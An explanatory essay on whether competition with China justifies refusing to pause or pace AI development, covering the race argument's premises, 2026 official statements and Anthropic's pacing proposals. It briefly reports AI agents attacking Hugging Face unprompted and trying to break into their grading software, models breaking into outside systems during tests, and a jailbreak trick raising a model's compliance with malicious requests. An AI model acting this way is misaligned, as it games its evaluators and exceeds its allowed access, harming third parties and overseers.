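# The AI arms-race argument: whether competition with China makes a pause too costly, and whether the same reasoning fits other technologies

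## What the race argument says

The race argument is that the United States should not pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence, because a rival state, usually China, would carry on and overtake it. In September 2026 it became the main official answer to a call for restraint from inside the industry. On 12 September the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, but President Donald Trump did not. He told reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there, since "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed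 some guardrails but also did not want the country to lose its lead.

According to the race argument, slowing AI development would mean losing the lead to China, which would end in disaster. Each of these outcomes depends on several steps. People who agree about one step often disagree about the next, so it helps to consider them separately, after defining a few terms.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies build these models with compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. Much of that power comes from advanced chips, so a government that wants to hold a rival back may refuse to sell them. The lead is how far one side's best systems are ahead of the other's, usually given in months.

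Much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, or whose existence is in dispute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable still. One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which are then better at building their own. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably already visible in the role of coding agents in AI engineering. Amodei goes further and writes that the process is starting across the industry, including at his own company. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything.

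Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead grow. If two developers are six months apart and both improve at the same steady rate, the capability gap between them stays the same. If the rate of improvement rises with capability, the leader always improves faster, so the capability gap widens even though the leader is still six months ahead.

The same process worries people who fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct. Amodei cites an incident in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked, and tried to break into the software that was grading them. He concedes that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears a more capable swarm with the same inclinations.

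### From rival companies to rival states

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories complained of a race between laboratories, but opponents of a pause soon raised competition with China. That April Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. In June the investor Marc Andreessen argued more generally that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*). Amodei objects to the 2023 proposal for a different reason. He thinks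 the models of the time were too weak to teach safety researchers much, so there was little to do with the extra months.

The rivalry between states moved to the centre of the race argument in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. Talk of a race between states had begun earlier. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who had spoken privately with President Biden's senior officials and recalled that every such conversation came back to China. R1 made the threat more plausible. In July 2025 Trump told an event named "Winning the AI Race" that America would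 win.

The older rivalry between AI companies continues. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a critic who says that the actual race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the US-China story. If that is right, American firms are racing mainly against each other and citing China as the reason.

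### The five premises

The race argument goes through only if all of the following are true.

- Prize: being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
- Persistence: the rival goes on if we stop.
- Margin: the pause would use up the lead.
- Ranking: losing the lead is worse than the danger added by speed.
- No other means: neither a mutual pause nor slowing the rival would do instead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a shorter list of assumptions for a more ambitious view, which they call AGI Racing. On this view, a state should let the aim of reaching AGI first drive its decisions about AI. The four assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon; that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals; that a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage; and that some other actor is racing or is likely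 to. The first three roughly make up Prize, and the fourth is close to Persistence. They leave out Margin, which is reasonable because they ask whether to speed up, while a pause raises the further question of how much time a country can spare. Someone can also accept the race argument without wanting to accelerate, as long as they think the present speed should not drop.

Prize has a strong and a weak form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the strong one four days before Amodei's essay appeared, saying that if China were to pull away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). In the weak form, AI brings economic and military benefits, the leading country gets more of them, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. If only the weak form is true, a pause still means giving up some of these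 benefits, but that is an ordinary loss that a government can weigh against the safety gained. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published a similar objection, that American superiority is beneficial on the margin but the language of racing turns this marginal benefit into a categorical imperative.

If Persistence fails, the rival either stops too or was never pursuing the same goal, so a pause does not weaken the United States' relative position. Advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever America did, according to *counter considerations on ai arms races*, an essay on an online forum. Rendall and colleagues question whether China is racing in the first place, since it does not yet appear to them determined to reach superintelligence first.

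Margin is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the leader is nine months ahead and pauses for six. If the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did, the leader will still be three months ahead, so the argument fails against a six-month pause but succeeds against a year-long one. Assessing Margin therefore requires knowing how long the pause is meant to last. The calculation also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which is doubtful if the follower has been learning from the leader's models.

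The deepest disagreement is over Ranking. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and anyone who agrees with him can easily accept the premise, because speed then adds little danger and almost any loss of position is worse. Rendall and colleagues think that in a race humanity could lose control altogether, leaving a superintelligence rather than any state on top of the international order. On that view, it matters much less which country built it. Two further considerations favour the race argument. Safety research may itself depend on having more capable models to study, so slowing down may improve safety less than it seems to, a point Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before criticising the view. The other consideration follows from Persistence: if China carries on regardless, an American pause removes only the American share of the danger. If Ranking fails even so, the United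 States should pause and accept being overtaken, a conclusion few politicians would want to defend.

The race argument assumes that two alternatives would fail: an agreement under which both sides stop, and measures that slow China while the United States slows itself. Amodei wants the second as well as talks. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he used his essay to ask Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. If either alternative works, the United States can gain time without surrendering its lead. But the two may conflict. China's commerce ministry took the essay as a hostile act, and a government under a chip embargo has less reason to trust the state that imposed it.

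The race argument fails if any one of its premises is false, but that would not show that a pause is wise. Some objections to a pause have nothing to do with China, such as the delay to medical benefits or the suspicion that large companies want rules that would hobble smaller ones. The premises are also connected. Someone who expects rapid recursive self-improvement has more reason to believe in the prize for winning, and also more reason to fear the effects of moving fast.

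### An arms race or a race with a finish line

"Race" can mean two different things, and Prize looks quite different under each. An arms race in the usual sense is open-ended. SIPRI, the peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the older theory of arms races as a process of action and reaction, in which one state fears another and builds up its forces, and the other sees this and builds up in turn. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before 1914, and no particular number of ships would have counted as winning. A running race, by contrast, ends when somebody crosses the finish line.

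Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a competition in AI as a race only if it leads to a decisive strategic advantage. They point out that there is no GDP race, although every country would like a larger economy. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the strategist Alvin Graylin, a critic of the American approach, describes a similar view in Washington, that whoever crosses the finish line first wins a permanent advantage, so the only rational course is to accelerate as hard as possible and deny China chips. But when Trump took up the race in July 2025, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described a competition with "no clear prize or finish line".

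If the race has a finish line close ahead, a three-month delay could decide everything and leave the loser no second attempt. In an open-ended contest, the same delay temporarily leaves a country weaker than it might have been, and later effort can make up the difference. But in an open-ended contest, the rival's reactions also matter. If each side builds because the other does, American speed is one cause of Chinese speed, and American policy can no longer treat Persistence as a fixed fact about China. Both sides can then end up worse off in absolute terms, even if one has gained relative power. The two pictures are compatible, since rivals can react to each other on the way to a finish line, but a speaker who means both by "AI arms race" has to support two claims.

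### A unilateral pause, a mutual pause and pacing

Proposals to slow AI differ in who would slow down and by how much. In a unilateral pause, one side stops developing more capable models, whatever the other does. All five premises apply directly to this proposal, and the race argument is strongest against it. But hardly anyone proposes a unilateral pause for a whole country. Individual companies have done something like this. *The AI safety debate*, in The Indian Express, recounts that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after its own security incidents. But when one American company stops, its American competitors carry on, and the US lead may barely change.

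The best-known advocates of a pause want a mutual one, in which both sides halt under an agreement that each can verify. The activist group PauseAI wants a treaty that China signs too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the most famous advocate, writes that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international moratorium, reached in stages. The heads of the AI companies would agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

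All three appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a bilateral agreement with China. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The supporter then guesses at the real objection and answers each guess. If the worry is that China would refuse, it is still worth making the offer and having a framework ready in case a serious accident changes minds. If the worry is that China would cheat, each side should monitor the other's data centres. If the worry is that the economy would suffer, existing chatbots could keep running, since only the training of new models would slow. The opponent answers each point by saying that China will race ahead while America unilaterally pauses.

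Alexander plainly sympathises with the supporter and makes the opponent a fool. A better opponent would have pressed the second objection, that if China secretly broke the agreement, America would be pausing alone without knowing it. The supporter admits that this is a serious worry. Still, the satire identifies a real mistake. The purpose of a treaty is to make Persistence false, so asserting Persistence again does not answer a proposal for one. The objector has to defend No other means, by arguing that China would not sign or that inspectors could not catch it cheating.

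Pacing means slowing capability growth without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says he does not want model training to stop. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. Two months after the first essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. He therefore accepts much of the race argument against a halt but rejects it as a reason to maintain the current speed.

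Pacing can be unilateral or mutual, and Amodei's plan has elements of both. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting outside evaluators. Amodei then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an understanding with China. From Beijing's side, a slowdown among democracies is unilateral, so Margin applies to it as it would to a pause. Amodei hopes that slowing down might add a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and he holds that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. Without an agreement with China, though, China would have the extra year too, and the American lead would survive only if it were already longer than a year or if the limits on chips kept China from making full use of the time.

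## The case for keeping the lead and not pausing

Amodei would give up part of the American lead to make time for safety work, but the officials who answered him in September 2026 wanted to keep all of it. They made their case mostly in posts, interviews and answers to committees, and they rarely said how a lead in AI would become power over other countries. Other writers have explained the steps in between, which makes the argument stronger and easier to check.

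### What officials said

Trump gave his fullest answer in posts on Truth Social on 14 September. He repeated that whoever wins AI wins, Scribner reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. A day earlier he had said the dire warnings were exaggerated, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

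Treasury Secretary Bessent stated Persistence plainly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). On 8 September he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away and that there was "no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He also indicated that the large US defence budget would not protect the country. The Straits Times noted that he seemed to be addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Someone trying to persuade them to accept construction has a motive to describe the stakes as total.

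Yet Bessent also thinks the American position is very strong. In Dallas that week he said that the United States had half of the world's computing power in 2025 and would have 80 per cent by 2028, against 15 per cent for China, according to IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028*. He also said that Chinese central planning on AI "will never work". These claims are hard to reconcile with America having no time to spare. Bessent could reply that the lead is large because nobody has slowed down, but then he would have to say how much of it a given delay would erase.

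House Speaker Johnson was more cautious. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he told CNN on 13 September, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). But he also said it was fine for companies to slow down voluntarily. In an NBC interview, he asked for strict regulation to keep AI under control, so long as it did not suffocate innovation, according to Infobae's *El presidente de la Cámara de Representantes de EEUU alertó* (2026). Johnson seems to object specifically to Congress ordering a halt. But if such a halt would let China overtake, so would a voluntary one of the same length, although companies could end a voluntary halt sooner.

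The White House set out the official policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan declared that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and in it Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction gives milder reasons than Bessent's. It says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits, which is the weak form of Prize. It also compares the contest to the space race, but that comparison fits the strong form poorly, because the Soviet Union remained a superpower for two decades after Americans landed on the Moon.

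The administration said that the bottleneck to AI's full potential is slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, and not necessarily the availability of models. If so, a country could stop training new frontier models for a while and still get much of the benefit by making better use of existing ones.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter makes sense only if a lead in AI can turn into a decisive strategic advantage. The best-known argument that it can is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He expected that AI systems would soon do the work of AI researchers, and that large numbers of them might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. If progress ran ten times faster, a six-month lead would be equal to five years at the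 old speed. To show what a technological lead can do in war, he pointed to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition a few decades ahead in technology destroyed a large Iraqi army with few losses of its own. Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to have a lead so that it could give up some of it if it needed time to make its systems safe.

The mechanism begins with recursive self-improvement, which lets the leading developer improve its systems faster. Its government could then use those systems to find weaknesses in a rival's networks faster than the defenders could repair them, sort far more intercepted material than human analysts can read, design weapons, and run factories with fewer workers. The leader could use these advantages to keep the follower behind, for instance by sabotaging its data centres or threatening to. The follower might then never catch up, however good its engineers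 were.

An example with invented figures shows what the first step requires. The leader reaches a capability of 1 at month 0, and the follower reaches that level and every later one exactly six months after the leader. Each cell gives the leader's capability, then the follower's.

| Month | Steady addition: 1 unit a year | Steady doubling: every 12 months | Accelerating: doublings take 12, 6, then 3 months |
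|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 1.0 | 1.4 and 1.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 and 1.5 | 2.0 and 1.4 | 2.0 and 1.4 |
| 18 | 2.5 and 2.0 | 2.8 and 2.0 | 4.0 and 2.0 |
| 21 | 2.8 and 2.3 | 3.4 and 2.4 | 8.0 and 2.8 |

If capability grows by a fixed amount each period, the leader stays half a unit ahead. If it doubles at a steady rate, which is ordinary exponential growth, the gap in units grows but the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if the doublings speed up, in which case it is nearly three times as capable as the follower by month 21. That happens only if AI speeds up the search for improvements faster than the improvements become harder to find. Aschenbrenner gave reasons to expect this, but the officials assumed it, if they had it in mind at all.

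Even in the accelerating case, the follower reaches a capability of 8 at month 27, still only six months late. A permanent lead requires something more, such as the leader using those six months to stop the follower, or the follower progressing more slowly. If the follower had so little compute that each doubling took twice as long, it would need 42 months for the three doublings that the leader finished in 21. Having started six months late, it would arrive 27 months behind. Bessent's projection for 2028, if it came true, would make slower progress by the follower the more plausible route to a lasting lead.

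The example also supposes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, China is about six or seven months behind, and would be thirteen or fourteen months behind without drafting. Drafting covers all the gains a follower gets from trailing a leader, including those from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reported that Bessent told a House committee distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal". If he is right about how much Chinese companies copy, faster American progress speeds up China's progress too, and the lead compounds less. A company could prevent some of this copying by keeping its best model for internal research, but it would give up the revenue from selling it.

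### The danger of being behind for a year

One can oppose a pause without believing in a decisive strategic advantage. Prasad and Welch did so in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, in response to the 2023 pause letter. They think AI is an "indefinite" race, meaning an open-ended one in which the aim is to stay ahead at all times. Their example of such a race is the naval race between Britain and Germany. Germany passed five laws between 1898 and 1912 to enlarge its fleet, and in 1906 Britain unveiled HMS Dreadnought, a faster battleship with far more guns than any other.

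Prasad and Welch conclude that falling behind is dangerous even if a country can later recover. If Chinese leaders saw that they had caught up with the United States but did not expect to stay level, they might move against Taiwan while they could. The historian Nick Mulder calls this now-or-never pressure "temporal claustrophobia". One of his examples is Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in late 1941 because they thought their dependence on it would only grow.

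The Japanese example works at least as well against the argument. Japan attacked a stronger country because it expected its position to get worse, and a widening American lead could put the same pressure on China. Bauschard (2026) raises this objection in *The Race to What?*, citing a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan, or disrupt the American AI effort, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Prasad and Welch do not show why a temporary Chinese lead would be more dangerous than a widening American one.

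Their second historical argument rests on the economics of the Second World War. Germany and Japan outmatched the Allies in operations and technology at first, but the larger Allied economies eventually overwhelmed them. Prasad and Welch infer that AI matters in war because it could raise a country's output and because civilian uses quickly become military ones. This is a good reason to want AI's economic benefits, but since the early technological leaders lost the war, it is a poor reason to fear a short delay.

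The argument is most convincing for cyber defence. Bauschard criticises race rhetoric but accepts that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with AI that American systems could not detect or counter. A year of that could do great harm even if the United States caught up afterwards. The United States therefore has good reason to keep up in cyber defence, but this does not rule out a slowdown small enough to leave it ahead. Amodei likewise accepts that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead. Prasad and Welch go further, writing that the United States should work on increasing its lead unless the safety concerns become overwhelming.

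### A lead in what?

Bauschard mainly complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead do not say what China would lead in. One country can have the best model for mathematics while another has more AI in its factories and a stronger robotics industry. He would ask whether the advantage works outside a benchmark, whether it is large enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, and whether it would outlast the next model release. Drones need minerals, factories and trained units as well as software.

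In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) gives a clearer answer than the officials do. In his view, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads in open-weight models, citing three billion downloads in six months for the Chinese model Qwen, and he believes Amodei's plan would hurt the United States in both contests. But downloads measure adoption and influence and are not evidence that a country could dominate its rivals by force, so a Chinese lead of this sort supports only the weak form of Prize.

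Bessent's claim needs the most explanation. He said that even Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, would not matter if China pulled well ahead in AI, but he named no capability that would defeat it. Amodei agrees about the danger and is more specific, expecting AI-driven drones to let China dominate democracies militarily. Military analysts could at least test that claim if they knew how many drones China would have, how much better they would be, and how long the other side would take to copy them or shoot them down.

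### Whether a Chinese lead is worse than an accident

In June 2026 Bessent said America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). On 15 September a member of the House Financial Services Committee said it did not matter who developed superintelligence first, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet's *【ＡＩ】貝森特強調美國須保持對華AI技術領先* (2026). Bessent replied, "It does matter whether the good guys or the bad guys have this." That is a good answer only if somebody can control a superintelligence, which critics of racing doubt.

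Amodei wants to slow down, but he gives a fuller argument for keeping the lead. He thinks that if China led, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of misaligned AI that American companies are carefully preventing, and that if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies. This argument depends on American companies being more careful than Chinese ones. Amodei runs one of the American companies, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a reason to doubt how careful they are.

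Another reason for the ranking is that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. If machines did their work, a government might never fall. Someone who finds this likely can reasonably consider an authoritarian victory almost as bad as extinction. But the same reasoning should make people wary of any government with unchallenged dominance, including their own.

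Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would raise the probability of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points, while continuing at the present speed would raise the probability of a catastrophic accident by 2 points. Continuing is then better if a Chinese lead would be more than a tenth as bad as the accident. If continuing raised the accident risk by 10 points instead, a Chinese lead would have to be more than half as bad as the accident. Two people who agree on how bad a Chinese lead would be can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about how likely an accident is.

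Estimates of the danger from AI differ enormously. Infobae reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction linked to AI in the next decade above 10 per cent, though he considers the risk manageable. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismiss such concerns as overblown or self-serving. But a company can profit from a true warning, so showing that a warning is self-serving does not show that it is overblown. By November Trump was telling Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management (*‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). This is more defensible than calling the danger a hoax, but he still gave no reason to think the bad elements were small.

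Bessent takes the risk more seriously. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that he told the House committee his department had worked on safety nonstop since Anthropic released Mythos, a model whose cyber capabilities alarmed the government. Instead of a slowdown, he would hold developers liable for what they build. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms it could pay for. It protects much less against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, which is the kind that worries advocates of a slowdown.

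## The case for leading in order to set the standards

Trump and Bessent want to keep the American lead intact. Others would use it to set rules that the rest of the world adopts and to allow time for work on safety. This middle position has a state version, in which a leading country's norms come to govern the technology elsewhere, and a company version, in which a leading developer adopts safety practices early and expects its competitors to copy them. Anthropic holds both views and stands to gain from both, since chip controls handicap its Chinese competitors and a reputation for responsible practices helps it hire. The two versions need separate evidence, because American laws could spread abroad even if American companies ignored one another's example.

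### A democratic lead over China

The fullest statement of the state version is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published four months before Amodei called for a slowdown. *2028* describes two possible outcomes. If Washington tightens its chip controls and makes distillation harder, American models would be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, which Anthropic says would give democracies breathing room to set the rules. If Washington does too little, Chinese models would be only a few months behind, and Chinese companies would sell cheap models and data centres to much of the world.

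Anthropic expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. Countries would compete over the capability of their models, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability during the economic upheaval. Anthropic still thinks the stakes are very high. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II marines.

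Anthropic argues that a long lead would also make AI safer. When developers are closely matched, they feel pressure to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic also thinks Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence about misuse by customers, but weaker evidence about who could keep control of a much more capable system, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have had models break into outside systems during tests.

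Most of the pressure to release early would remain even with a two-year lead over China, because the leading American laboratories would still be only a few months apart. In the second of his pacing essays, Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate those laboratories from one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

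A lead of 12 to 24 months may also be too short. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act, so the lead could run out before a law passes.

Other technology companies used China in policy arguments before Anthropic did. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Companies have since used the same argument to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and export controls. Unlike most of them, Anthropic wants more regulation of its own industry, but its proposals on chips and distillation would still help its business.

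### How a lead could turn into standards

Anthropic writes much more about getting a lead than about how the lead would produce rules that other countries follow. A lead could produce such rules through market share, conditions on chip and model sales, international standards bodies, or domestic laws that other countries copy. The history of 5G mobile networks and of European product law gives some idea of how well each might work.

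Market share matters because customers usually accept a supplier's default settings. Anthropic fears that China will gain influence this way by repeating what it calls the Huawei playbook, selling equipment that is cheap and "good enough". But in that example the supplier gains influence with second-best technology. Anthropic accepts that a more capable model is not sufficient, and that cheap, subsidised Chinese AI could outweigh that advantage. The United States might win more of these markets by cutting prices than by training a better model six months sooner.

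Setting conditions on access to chips is more promising. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. To join, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and meet the coalition's other standards. He contrasts this with the habit, formed with the internet and telecommunications, of spreading American technology as widely as possible.

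The United States has used chips as leverage over 5G. It had no large maker of 5G radio equipment, but in 2020 it barred chipmakers that relied on American tools from supplying Huawei without a licence. Britain then decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, citing the American sanctions. The United States had this leverage without leading in 5G, because Huawei could not replace the chips. AI chips give it the same kind of leverage, and American companies could train new models more slowly without weakening it. Conditions on access to American models are easier to escape, because a government that dislikes them can download a Chinese open-weight model if one is good enough for its purposes.

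Influence in standards bodies can come from research, patents and a very large home market, as it did for Chinese companies in 5G. Companies from many countries negotiate the technical standards for mobile networks through an industry group called 3GPP. In 2016, 3GPP chose how 5G would correct transmission errors, adopting Huawei's preferred method for control signals and one preferred by Qualcomm and others for data. South Korea and the United States launched the first commercial networks in April 2019, about seven months before China, but by then 3GPP had already finished the first full version of the standard.

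A lead in AI research would help in a standards body like 3GPP, which sets the standards for mobile networks, because whoever has already solved a problem can offer the first draft. But phone makers follow 3GPP's standards because a phone that ignores them cannot connect. An AI model still works if its developer skips the safety tests, so a safety standard needs some other means of enforcement.

The European Union shows how domestic law can spread abroad. In 2022 it required new phones to have a USB-C charging port by the end of 2024, and Apple switched new iPhones to USB-C worldwide in 2023. Europe had no leading smartphone company, but it had several hundred million customers, and one design for every country was cheaper than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. Other governments, including Brazil's, also modelled privacy laws on the EU's, which took effect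 in 2018. AI developers have a similar reason to train one model for the whole world, because training is so expensive. But they can cheaply vary the filters and terms of use by country, so rules about training would probably spread further than rules about what a model may say.

In both cases, having a large market or controlling a scarce input mattered more than being a few months ahead. An overwhelming lead might be different, since a country with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its rules, but that is the strong form of Prize again. More immediately, the United States has no binding federal safety standard for other countries to copy. California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws for AI developers, while Trump has told the companies to police themselves.

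The Toda Peace Institute objects to the coalition itself. If the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, it argues, governing them must extend beyond a group of democracies. It wants the United Nations involved in verification, and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Amodei hopes the coalition would eventually include the whole world, and Anthropic thinks talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. In the meantime, the chip embargo would work against both the wider coalition and the talks.

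### Amodei's plan and the race to the top

Anthropic has an older name for the company version, the "race to the top". In his November essay, Amodei explains that this means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then putting competitors at a disadvantage if they don't adopt it, rather than rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques, which anyone can adopt, and detailed analyses of risk.

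Amodei admits that there is "a real tension here", because a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' standards but also accelerates the field. He concedes in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in front. The newsletter writer thezvi emphasises both admissions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, induces its competitors to do the same, and he considers its safety standards woefully inadequate anyway. Amodei's defence would be stronger if he could show how much influence Anthropic would lose in second place, because without that estimate nobody can tell whether the extra influence justifies the extra speed.

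The September essay proposed a three-step plan. The first step was embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's and check whether it keeps its safety promises. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as test the finished product. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for this, because competitors who agree to hold back may break the law. The third step was coordination with China on four ascending levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

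In November he added five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

- Risk assessment: companies would have to assess a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as for its release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing: a government agency or an approved third party would test models, and the authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.
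- Embedded evaluators: companies would have to admit them by law.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Pacing: the authorities could stop training or deployment if a model reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

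Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks slowing down is not enough and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence.

Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, and it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not ready. Smaller research projects continue. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help with research on more capable successors, although the model may help with safety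 and security research immediately.

### Whether other companies follow

The best evidence for the race to the top comes from 12 September, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. He even used the phrase "employee-like access". The timing and wording make it very likely that Anthropic's example caused the promise.

On 16 November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which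 staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information from it for security or commercial reasons. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo can still publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions OpenAI requests affect its conclusions.

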